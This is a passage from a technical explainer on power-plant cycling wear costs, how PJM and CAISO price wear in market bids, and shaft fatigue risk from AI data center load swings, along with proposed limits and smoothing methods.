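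3. It fitted a statistical model of yearly cost against accumulated damage. The slope gives the cost of one more cycle, including the cost of having to do later overhauls sooner.
4. It checked the result against repair orders, temperature records and interviews with plant staff.

These are the published medians, in 2011 dollars per megawatt of the plant's capacity. They exclude fuel and the cost of replacing power during breakdowns.

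| Plant type | Hours offline before a warm start | Hot start | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coal | 4–24 | $94 | $157 | $147 |
| Large coal | 12–40 | $59 | $65 | $105 |
| Supercritical coal | 12–72 | $54 | $64 | $104 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 5–40 | $35 | $55 | $79 |
| Large gas turbine | 2–3 | $32 | $126 | $103 |
| Aircraft-derived gas turbine | 0–1 | $19 | $24 | $32 |
| Gas-fired steam | 4–48 | $36 | $58 | $75 |

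Supercritical plants run at such high pressure that the water turns to steam without boiling. Combined-cycle plants use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. By these figures, a cold start of a large 500-megawatt coal plant costs $52,500. A substantial change of load costs the same plant about $1,200 but can happen every day, and ramping faster than normal can multiply that cost by 1.5 to 10.

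In two rows a warm start costs more than a cold one, although a cold start should cost more because it heats the metal through a wider temperature range. The discrepancy probably reflects the small and varied samples behind the medians. The middle half of the estimates for a cold start of a small coal plant runs from $87 to $286 per megawatt. Supercritical plants look cheap to start partly because the ones in the sample rarely stopped, and Kumar and colleagues warn that frequent cycling would be much more expensive for these plants.

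All these figures are lower bounds; the firm left its upper estimates out of the public report. It found both bounds by setting the cycling costs in its statistical model higher and lower until chance could no longer explain the poor fit. The firm also sells cycling studies and software, which it recommends for unusual plants, so it has an interest in owners taking these costs seriously.

The fitting also involved considerable judgment. For plants designed to run steadily, the firm typically required that 50 to 75 percent of wear costs be unrelated to changes in load. The data could therefore affect the cycling share only within the range of 25 to 50 percent. One client objected that its estimate ignored $10 million of boiler tubes that would soon need replacing. When the firm added this future cost to the model, the estimate rose by only about 15 percent, because past costs had already been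 climbing.

The estimates also assume that a plant cycles no more than 75 percent as much as it did in the past. If it begins to cycle much more, which is when people most need the estimates, creep and fatigue reinforce each other and each start costs more.

### When owners spend less on repairs

Kumar's 2020 update projects that hot and warm starts of older steam plants will cost slightly less in 2030 than in the 2012 estimates, partly because owners are spending less on plants they may soon close. But the plants break down more often when damage goes unrepaired. In 2012, the median estimate was that one extra hot start a year raised a small coal plant's forced outage rate, the share of time it is broken down when needed, by 0.0086 percentage points. The update's estimate is 0.0194 points, or about 1.7 hours over a year of otherwise continuous operation.

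Repair spending is therefore a poor proxy for wear in a plant near retirement. A unit commitment program that counts the lower start cost but not the added breakdowns would start a neglected plant more often. An owner who plans to close the plant soon may be right to let it wear out, since its remaining life has little value to them, but grid operators still have to replace the power when the plant fails.

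### Cycling costs against fuel savings

Wind and solar power make other plants start and change output more often. The *Western Wind and Solar Integration Study Phase 2* (Lew, Brinkman and colleagues, NREL, 2013) used the firm's estimates and simulated a year of operation in the western United States to test whether the extra wear would cancel the benefit of wind and solar.

High levels of wind and solar power saved about $7 billion a year in fuel and caused $35 million to $157 million in cycling costs, according to *New Report*, the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement of the results. The cycling costs were therefore 0.5 to 2.2 percent of the fuel savings. Even if the true cost of wear were five times the upper figure, it would offset only about a ninth of the savings. NREL notes that the study left out the cost of building the wind and solar plants.

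The cost looks larger to the owners of the fossil plants. The trade magazine EC&M puts it at $0.47 to $1.28 per megawatt-hour for the average plant, and an NREL fact sheet puts the increase in operating costs at 2 to 5 percent. These owners also sell less electricity, while the fuel savings go largely to others. Wear at particular plants can be much heavier than the averages suggest. Kumar and colleagues describe a few units taking most of the cycling.

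NREL found that the largest effect came from coal plants having to change output more often, rather than from starts. *Cost Impacts of Cycling Coal-Fired Power Plants* similarly estimates that running a plant at lower output raises the cost of its electricity more than extra shutdowns do. It also estimates that going from one cold start a year to six or twelve raises a plant's fixed costs by about 10 percent.

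### Counting starts as hours

Gas turbine manufacturers often set the time of the next overhaul in equivalent operating hours, which add a fixed number of hours for each start. Grid operators use the same idea. In its *Manual 15: Cost Development Guidelines*, PJM (2025) gives this formula:

equivalent hours = hours run + (starting factor × starts) + (peaking factor × hours above normal full load)

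Suppose each start counts as 20 hours of operation and an overhaul is due after 24,000 equivalent hours. A turbine that runs 8,000 hours a year with 10 starts adds 8,200 equivalent hours a year and needs an overhaul after 2.9 years. One that runs 2,000 hours a year with 250 starts adds 7,000 and needs an overhaul after 3.4 years. If the overhaul costs $6 million, each equivalent hour costs $250 and each start costs $5,000. An optimizer can use these figures directly as wear costs.

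The formula assumes that hours and starts use up the same life. Some manufacturers count them separately and call for an overhaul when either reaches its limit. A turbine with 12,000 hours and 600 starts would be due for an overhaul by the formula, but would be only halfway to separate limits of 24,000 hours and 1,200 starts. Separate limits suit a machine in which starts crack some parts and steady heat damages others. Adding hours and starts makes more sense when both damage the same part, though a simple sum leaves out how creep and fatigue reinforce each other.

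Many owners pay the manufacturer for maintenance under a long-term agreement, with charges that can depend on starts, hours or both. When charges depend on starts, the owner pays for each start long before any part fails, so the cost of slow damage appears in the accounts soon after the decision that caused it. The manufacturer takes on the risk that the factor it uses to estimate wear is wrong.

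### Limiting stress during the start

A start-up controller can also protect the metal without including damage in its objective. It measures the surface temperature of a thick part, measures the temperature deeper inside or estimates it with a model, and calculates the stress from the two. If the stress approaches a set limit, the controller slows the rise in steam temperature or turbine load. An MPC controller can minimize the time or cost of the start, with the stress limit as a constraint.

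In the earlier example of the 10-centimetre wall, cutting the heating rate from 150°C to 75°C an hour would halve the thermal stress. If the S-N curve with k = 4 applied, each start would then do a sixteenth of the fatigue damage. This is only a rough guide, because the exponent differs where the metal deforms permanently, but it shows why a slower start can be worth the extra fuel and lost sales.

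The limit is easier to set than a price because the designer can calculate it from the number of starts the part should survive. But it doesn't reduce the number of starts, so a unit commitment program with no wear cost could still schedule a gentle start every day. A fixed limit also puts no cost on the wear from starts that stay within it, and someone has to lower it as creep uses up the part's life.

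Operators can also reduce thermal stress by keeping a unit hot between runs, and by adding bypass pipes that let the steam reach a temperature close to the turbine's before it enters. Kumar and colleagues recommend both. They also list the units with the lowest cycling costs in each group, and attribute those low costs partly to gentle procedures and slow heating. Among small coal plants, a cold start costs $94 per megawatt for the listed units and $147 for the whole group. For supercritical plants, the figures are $99 and $104. Because the firm chose these units for their low costs, the comparison exaggerates what another owner could gain by copying their methods.

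### Wear costs and market power in PJM

In a wholesale electricity market, the grid operator runs the unit commitment using costs that plant owners submit. Wear affects the schedule only if the market's rules allow owners to include its cost in their offers.

An owner that overstates its costs normally risks losing the sale, because the grid operator can buy from someone else. The operator loses this protection when a power line is full and only a few plants on the far side can meet demand. PJM tests for this by checking whether it could meet demand without that supplier and the two largest others. If it could not, PJM may replace the owner's chosen price with a cost-based offer if that is lower. The cost-based offer then limits what the owner can charge, and any exaggerated wear cost in it becomes profit. The owner of the small coal plant in the earlier example could nearly double its claim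 for a start, from $31,400 to $60,000, and describe the extra $28,600 as damage that will appear in several years.

PJM's rules allow a start cost made up of fuel, the electricity used during the start, and a maintenance adder. The adder can include repairs that depend on starts or running hours, such as replacing turbine blades or boiler parts. It can't include yearly inspections, work on buildings, storm damage or ordinary staff wages. Owners document their spending over the past 10 or 20 years, or over the plant's whole history if that is shorter. PJM's independent market monitor reviews the adder, and PJM must approve it before owners can use it. For minor maintenance, owners of many types of plant can use a standard figure instead.

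The current rules follow an effort to make these claims more uniform. In November 2022, a PJM committee endorsed a package to standardize maintenance costs (RTO Insider, *PJM MRC Briefs*, 2022), and the federal regulator approved an overhaul (RTO Insider, *FERC Approves PJM Variable Maintenance Adder Proposal*). The revisions PJM prepared in 2026 are narrower. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) proposes to clarify the formats of the adders, and *Manual 15, Cost Development Guidelines* (Dropkin, 2026) describes changes only to frequency regulation.

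Past repair spending is easy to check but slow to reflect new damage. Suppose a turbine starts 20 times a year and needs $400,000 of repairs a year. Its ten-year record gives a repair cost of $20,000 per start. The turbine then starts 60 times a year for three years, but the annual repair bill does not change because the new cracks are still growing. The latest ten-year record now contains 320 starts and the same $4 million of repairs, so the estimated repair cost falls to $12,500 per start. The lower estimate encourages still more starts, even though damage is building up faster.

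A forecast of future repairs would respond sooner to a change in how a plant is used. But PJM would have to judge a model like Intertek APTECH's, whose results depend partly on the analyst's assumptions, and the owner would profit from a high estimate. The historical rule makes false claims harder, but it undercharges for wear when a plant's use changes.

### Battery wear in California's reference bids

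The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has the same concern about batteries on its grid. Their capacity grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to 16,531 in June 2026 (Duenas Melendez, 2026, *Straw Proposal on Default Energy Bids, Uplift, and State-of-Charge Management Topic Groups*). When a supplier could use local market power, CAISO may replace its bid with a default energy bid, a reference price agreed in advance and meant to match the supplier's cost. In *Energy Storage and Distributed Energy Resources Phase 4* (2021), CAISO asked FERC to extend default energy bids to batteries.

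A battery's reference bid has to cover the cost of charging, the wear from cycling, and the income lost by selling now instead of later. CAISO included this opportunity cost so that a battery would not run empty before the hours with the highest prices.

Suppose a battery is charged at $30 per megawatt-hour. After losses, each megawatt-hour it delivers costs $35, and wear adds $25, for a total of $60. The price is $70 in the afternoon and will be $90 in the evening. With a reference bid of $60, the market would discharge the battery in the afternoon for a profit of $10 and leave it empty in the evening, when it could have earned $30. The wear is the same either way, because the battery discharges only once. The right afternoon bid is therefore $90, and wear affects that bid only if the evening price falls below $60.

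This makes an inflated claim hard to recognize. A bid of $150 could reflect market power, an expected price spike or the wear from a deep cycle. In the trading example with the $3,000 battery, the wear cost ranged from about $40 to $280 per megawatt-hour, depending on the depth of the cycle. Basing the wear cost on lost future income instead of the purchase price would change these figures. A coal plant's owner can show receipts for new boiler tubes, but a battery's owner may have only a model of how the battery ages.

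CAISO has had a related problem with make-whole payments, which cover the shortfall when a supplier follows instructions but earns less in the market than its bid costs. If a battery's bid overstates its costs, the payment can be too high. According to Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process*, proving systematic abuse takes considerable resources, so in November 2024 CAISO proposed changing the calculation instead. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves CAISO Energy Storage Bid Cost Recovery Changes* reports that the regulator accepted the changes.

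The reference bids are now under review. They rely on results from earlier market runs, which can be out of date by the time the battery operates. Duenas Melendez compares a fixed reference bid with one that varies by time of day. CAISO prefers the varying bid and plans a draft final proposal by the end of 2026.

CAISO is also considering a different kind of bid for batteries. Owners now submit a price for each hour and have to guess how prices will move. Under the new concept, an owner would submit one bid for the value of ending the period with more or less energy stored than at the start. The market's software would then plan the charging and discharging, with an objective that includes the battery's operating costs and the value of the energy left at the end. If those costs included wear, the software, unlike PJM's regulation signal, could balance wear against grid needs when choosing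 each cycle.

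## AI training loads and fatigue in generator shafts

Starting and stopping a power plant fatigues it through heat, usually over years. A customer whose demand rises and falls many times a second could fatigue the plant much faster by twisting the shaft between the turbine and the generator back and forth. Grid engineers are concerned that data centers training artificial intelligence (AI) models could do this.

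### Why thousands of chips swing together

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). In each training step, every GPU processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before starting the next step. The GPUs therefore all compute at the same time, then all wait at the same time. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power draw of the H100, a widely used training chip, falls by 80 percent almost instantly when the exchange begins. A job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while exchanging results.

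The people who plan these sites have other priorities. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta planned a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 GPUs. They chose the power limit for each GPU, p, to maximize

N(p) × f(p)

where N is the number of GPUs that fit within the site's power supply and f is the speed of each one. Lowering the limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 slows each GPU by 5 percent but makes room for more of them, so total speed rises by a projected 9 percent. Nothing in this objective depends on how steadily the site draws its power. The shaft that the swings might damage belongs to another firm, as the batteries on PJM's regulation signal did. Meta dealt with the swings separately, because Ardestani and colleagues recognized that they could destabilize the grid and damage power equipment.

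Training steps often last seconds, whereas shafts vibrate many times a second. Sharp swings in a job's power draw can still contain frequencies that high, because any regular on-off pattern is mathematically a sum of smooth waves at multiples of its own frequency. If the job on 50,000 GPUs alternates evenly between 35 and 7 megawatts, with one full cycle every two seconds, its main wave is at 0.5 hertz (cycles per second) and has an amplitude of about 18 megawatts, measured from the middle of the wave to its peak. The wave at 19.5 hertz has an amplitude of about half a megawatt, or about 9 megawatts at a site twenty times as large. Real training steps vary in length, which spreads this power over neighbouring frequencies, while faster patterns within a step can add to it.

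### How a small swing becomes a large twist

The turbine turns the shaft, and the generator resists with a torque that rises and falls with its electrical output. A large steam unit has several turbine sections and a generator on one shaft, which acts like a spring between these heavy parts and lets them twist against each other. Each pattern of twisting, or torsional mode, has its own natural frequency. If the electrical load swings at that frequency, each cycle adds to the twisting.

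Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, put these natural frequencies between 5 and 55 hertz in *Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation* (2026). In their test case, a data center's load swings by 142 megawatts. A quarter of that swing reaches a thermal generator, which is 4 percent of the generator's rating. At 6 hertz, away from any torsional mode, the torque in the shaft also swings by about 4 percent of its rated value. At 15.7 hertz, which is a torsional mode, it swings by 104 percent, or about 26 times as much. The amplification for a nuclear unit was about 12 times.

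These factors depend heavily on damping, the friction and other losses that drain energy from the vibration. With a different damping assumption, the factor of 26 fell to 16. Arritt and colleagues say that manufacturers often document damping poorly. They also say that standard designs cover events such as short circuits and faulty synchronization but have no design case for a customer's load that fluctuates continually.

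### From the steel back to the data center

Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, start with the stress that a shaft can survive and work back to the swing that a data center can safely make. They model the turbine sections, generator and exciter (which supplies current for the generator's magnets) as a row of heavy discs joined by springs. For each disc,

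inertia × acceleration = applied torque − torque from neighbouring shaft sections − damping

The model gives the twist in each section of the shaft, and the stress follows from

stress = G × R × twist / L

where G is the steel's resistance to shearing, about 83 gigapascals, R is the radius of the section and L is its length. A section 50 centimetres thick and 2 metres long has a stress of about 18 megapascals when it twists by a tenth of a degree.

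Hossain and colleagues aim to keep the alternating stress below the steel's fatigue limit, the threshold at which fatigue damage begins. This suits such fast vibration better than a price on each cycle, which would be of little use when the wear is either practically zero or enough to ruin the shaft within a week. At 20 hertz, a shaft goes through 1.7 million cycles a day, so a stress that would break it after ten million cycles would do so in six days.

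The shaft also carries a steady stress from its normal work, which lowers the alternating stress it can tolerate. Engineers usually estimate this with the Goodman line:

alternating stress / fatigue limit + steady stress / breaking stress ≤ 1

Suppose a steel has a fatigue limit of 200 megapascals and breaks at 800. With a steady stress of 200, it can tolerate an alternating stress of 150.

Hossain and colleagues then calculate the data center's limit in four steps:

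1. For each frequency, they calculate the stress that one megawatt of swing at the generator causes in every shaft section. This gives the largest safe swing at that frequency. They also limit changes in rotor speed, which can make turbine blades vibrate.
2. They take the lowest of these limits and require the amplitudes of all the waves in the generator's output to add up to no more than that.
3. They change the data center's load in a standard model of the network and calculate what share of the change reaches each generator.
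4. They divide each generator's limit by its share. The lowest result is the data center's limit.

Hossain and colleagues use a small test grid with two thermal generators of about 900 megawatts each as their example. The generators can tolerate swings of only 10.56 and 9.18 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of their ratings, but an older industry guideline cited in the paper treats a single sudden change of up to half a generator's rating as safe.

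At one possible site for the data center, 28.34 percent of its swing reaches the more sensitive generator. Its limit is therefore 9.18 / 0.2834, or 32.39 megawatts. Hossain and colleagues simulated a swing of that amplitude at 20 hertz, a natural frequency of the shaft, and the stress stayed below the fatigue limit. They also calculated the limits at two sites with a more detailed model:

| Site | Share reaching the more sensitive generator | Limit by the four steps (MW) | Limit by the detailed model (MW) |
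|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 9 | 28% | 32.4 | 71.4 |
| Bus 7 | 80% | 11.5 | 74.5 |

The simpler method gave conservative limits at both sites but ranked them in the wrong order. Hossain and colleagues ruled out bus 7 because this method gave it a low limit, although the detailed model allowed slightly more there than at bus 9. They attribute the error to two inverter-based power sources near bus 7, which the network calculation represents poorly.

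Data centers can together damage a generator's shaft even if each keeps to its own limit. On a larger test grid, Hossain and colleagues placed data centers at twelve sites with individual limits of 35 to 84 megawatts. When all twelve varied their loads in the pattern worst for one generator, it received 55.6 megawatts of swing, about three times the 18.8 it could tolerate. Rainflow counting and Miner's rule showed that its shaft would break, though the paper gives no time to failure. The researchers then used an optimizer to find the limits that allowed the most total swing while protecting every generator. These were between 6 and 13 megawatts per site and totaled 122 megawatts, down from 752. Data centers with unrelated training jobs would rarely swing in step, so limits based on this worst case may be much stricter than necessary.

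Tesla funded this research and employs two of the five authors. It sells large batteries that can smooth a data center's load, so it stands to gain from strict limits. The method tends to produce such limits, but Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the higher figures from the detailed model.

### Hydroelectric units and a more detailed network

Chatterjee, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations*, found more margin for power swings at hydroelectric plants, which have attracted many data centers. Water around the turbine damps vibration more than steam or gas does. They simulated two units based on machines at the Grand Coulee dam in Washington State, with power swinging at each shaft's natural frequency by 5 to 6 percent of the unit's rating from peak to peak. The safety factor was 5.9 for the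 smaller unit and 3.8 for the larger, which means that both the steady and the alternating stress in the larger unit's shaft could be 3.8 times as high before it reached the Goodman line.

Chatterjee and colleagues present these figures as an illustration of their method. The shaft data come from a 1979 study, they assumed the type of steel, and later refurbishment may have changed the machines. Damping in water is also hard to estimate, and reducing it modestly in another unit they simulated greatly increased the vibration.

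They also reduce the fatigue limit measured on small polished specimens before applying it to a large shaft. A rough forged surface can reduce the limit to 40 to 50 percent of its laboratory value, and large size can reduce it to 50 to 60 percent. Together, the two effects leave 20 to 30 percent. Hossain and colleagues illustrate their fatigue limit with a curve for a steel specimen and do not say whether they corrected for surface and size. If they did not, their method could permit swings several times too large.

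*DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the electrical network and the shafts together, because each affects the other near resonance. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern states, funded the work and supplied data from three real generating units. Tang and colleagues used these data for ten generators on a standard test grid and assumed each shaft could safely tolerate alternating torque up to a tenth of its rated torque.

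At most frequencies between 15 and 35 hertz, a data center's load could swing by hundreds or thousands of megawatts before any shaft reached that level, but at 22.39 hertz it could swing by only 1.17 megawatts. At about that frequency, a 20-megawatt load swing made one generator's output swing by 26 megawatts, more than the whole disturbance. A method that divides the disturbance among the generators, like the one Hossain and colleagues use, would underestimate that generator's swing.

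Tang and colleagues conclude that a single limit for all frequencies may not work well. A limit low enough to protect the shafts at resonance is about a hundred times stricter than necessary at most other frequencies, while one that suits those frequencies lets the shafts exceed their fatigue limit at resonance. The largest torque swing also depended on the data center's location, and was 4.5 times as great at the worst site as at the best.

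However, the peaks are narrow, and the vibration takes time to build up. At 22.39 hertz, it took about 20 seconds to come within 1 percent of its full size, and the load had to hold that frequency throughout, for some 440 cycles. Whether real training jobs are that regular is an important open question.

### Whether an AI load has damaged a shaft

No published investigation appears to have traced shaft damage to an AI load. The evidence so far consists of simulations and electrical oscillations on real grids. Tang and colleagues cite reports of oscillations associated with large electronic loads in Texas, and a measured 23-hertz event that other researchers reproduced in simulation. They mention no broken or cracked shaft in connection with these events.

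Torsional vibration from other causes has broken generator shafts. The shaft at the Mohave power plant in the American Southwest failed in 1970 and again in 1971. The plant sent its power through a line with series capacitors, which let a long line carry more power. Together with the rest of the circuit, the capacitors created an electrical resonance. Such a resonance can make a shaft vibrate if its frequency and the frequency of one of the shaft's torsional modes add up to the grid frequency. On a 60-hertz grid, for example, a 40-hertz electrical resonance can drive a 20-hertz shaft mode. At Mohave, the vibration and the resonance reinforced each other through the line, so the vibration continued without a customer's load driving it.

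Arritt and colleagues describe a more recent crack in the rotor of a 617-megawatt unit. It started at small pits near impurities in the steel and grew mainly because of stress from torsional oscillation. Operators noticed a change in vibration and stopped the unit before the rotor broke, but the repair took eight to ten months and cost $270 million in lost generation. EPRI does not link this case to a data center, but the case shows how expensive such damage can be and that a flaw can start a crack in an otherwise sound shaft.

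### Proposed limits on load swings

Grid operators are not waiting for a confirmed case. According to Tang and colleagues, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, identified periodic computing loads as an oscillation risk in a 2025 white paper. Several operators and utilities have since drawn up limits, which Hossain and colleagues and Tang and colleagues describe:

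| Operator or utility | Limit | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 10 MW peak to peak in any 5 seconds, from 0.1 to 55 Hz | Still a proposal in October |
| PSEG Long Island | 3.5 MW amplitude in any two neighbouring frequency steps, averaged over 10 seconds, from 5 to 55 Hz | Issued |
| AESO (Alberta) | 16 kW per tenth of a second and 160 kW in total | Draft |
| American Transmission Company | 25 MW in less than 5 seconds, for loads above 200 MW | Proposal |
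| Southern Company | No figure, but loads must minimize swings in four frequency bands, including 5 to 55 Hz | Published requirements |

Hossain and colleagues object that the industry "has not presented any solid justification" for these numbers. The Texas limit is more than 60 times Alberta's total, which supports their objection. Utilities may have unpublished calculations, but a data center's owner cannot check a number without seeing how it was derived. Chatterjee and colleagues do cite a 2026 presentation by ERCOT on how such loads can fatigue turbine shafts.

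The Texas and Long Island limits could also be too loose at the worst frequencies. A peak-to-peak swing of 10 megawatts has an amplitude of 5 megawatts, about four times what Tang and colleagues found safe at 22.39 hertz. Long Island's limit is three times that value. This comparison depends on Tang and colleagues' test grid and the shaft limit they assumed, so it does not show that shafts in Texas or on Long Island are at risk.

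Enforcing a limit in the shaft band will require better measurements. Many grids rely on phasor measurement units, which estimate the size and timing of the grid's voltage and current waves dozens of times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) explains that the relevant standard guarantees their accuracy only for oscillations up to 5 hertz, or 2 hertz for some types. Above that, the units' filters can make a swing look smaller than it is, so a data center that exceeds the limit could appear to comply. Devices that record the electrical waveform itself avoid this problem but produce far more data.

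### What smoothing uses up

A data center can smooth its demand by keeping its GPUs busy during pauses in training. At Meta's site, Ardestani and colleagues did this with a program that runs calculations whose results nobody needs. The program runs continuously and measures how long its own instructions take. If the instructions slow down, the training job needs the GPU, so the program backs off. It can draw up to 800 watts per GPU, and on a large training cluster it removed the swings caused by training while slowing the job by less than 3 percent.

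This method uses electricity and computing time, and the lost computing time could matter more. If pauses made up a tenth of the time on 83,000 GPUs, filling them at 800 watts per GPU would use up to 6.6 megawatts on average, or $5.8 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A 3 percent slowdown would lose the output of about 2,500 GPUs. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs costs $3.7 million, so 2,500 GPUs would cost about $128 million.

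Jensen and colleagues put a battery and an electrical filter in each rack to smooth its power draw. The battery charges when the GPUs pause and discharges when they resume. Their 10-kilowatt prototype limited changes in the power drawn from the grid to 10 percent of its rating per second. According to their design equations, a 20-hertz swing would reach the grid at less than a thousandth of its original size.

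In a test with two old GPUs, the prototype used 19 percent less energy than dummy calculations. Part of the saving came from avoiding the warm-up of about 41 seconds that the dummy calculations needed, which would hardly matter in a training run lasting weeks. The percentage may therefore be quite different at a real data center.

The battery wears in place of the shaft, but probably not much. In an ageing model, it took about 60 years to fall to 80 percent of its capacity with one measured pattern of power use, and about ten years with deeper and more frequent swings. Each swing used less than 1 percent of the battery's capacity. The depth formula from the trading simulations, though fitted to a different type of cell, gives a similar lifetime, about 15 years for one cycle of 1 percent every 22 seconds. Nobody has tested these lifetimes, and 60 years is about twice as long as lithium iron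 phosphate cells have existed. The cycles are shallow partly because the prototype's battery is larger than it needs to be, so the owner avoids wear by paying for extra capacity.

Supercapacitors, which store charge without chemical reactions, handle fast power swings better than batteries but hold less energy. In *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers*, Bana, Zakkia and colleagues (2026) simulated a supercapacitor device at a data center's grid connection, and the device absorbed most of a 5-hertz oscillation. They work for Hitachi Energy, which makes power-grid equipment.

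Another option is to disconnect a data center when its power draw swings at a dangerous frequency. Southern Company's rules provide for this, and Arritt and colleagues favour similar protection because it avoids switching off generators. However, disconnecting a data center loses training time, and the sudden loss of a large load can itself disturb the grid. Jensen and colleagues describe an example from July 2024, when data centers in Northern Virginia drawing 1.5 gigawatts disconnected at once after a power line fault, and grid operators had to take emergency action.

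A storage controller can also balance wear on the storage against the power swings it removes. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) combines a battery with a supercapacitor. Its objective charges $20 for each megawatt-hour that passes through the battery and $5 for each that passes through the supercapacitor, and it penalizes swings that exceed set limits. At these prices, absorbing a steady 20-megawatt oscillation would cost about $255 an hour in battery wear or $64 in supercapacitor wear, so the objective favors using the supercapacitor for the fast swings.

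The controller targeted a slow, 0.5-hertz oscillation of the whole grid and, in simulation, reduced it from 20 megawatts to less than 1 megawatt. The simulation's quarter-second time steps were too long to represent oscillations faster than 2 hertz, so it could not test whether the same controller would protect a shaft.
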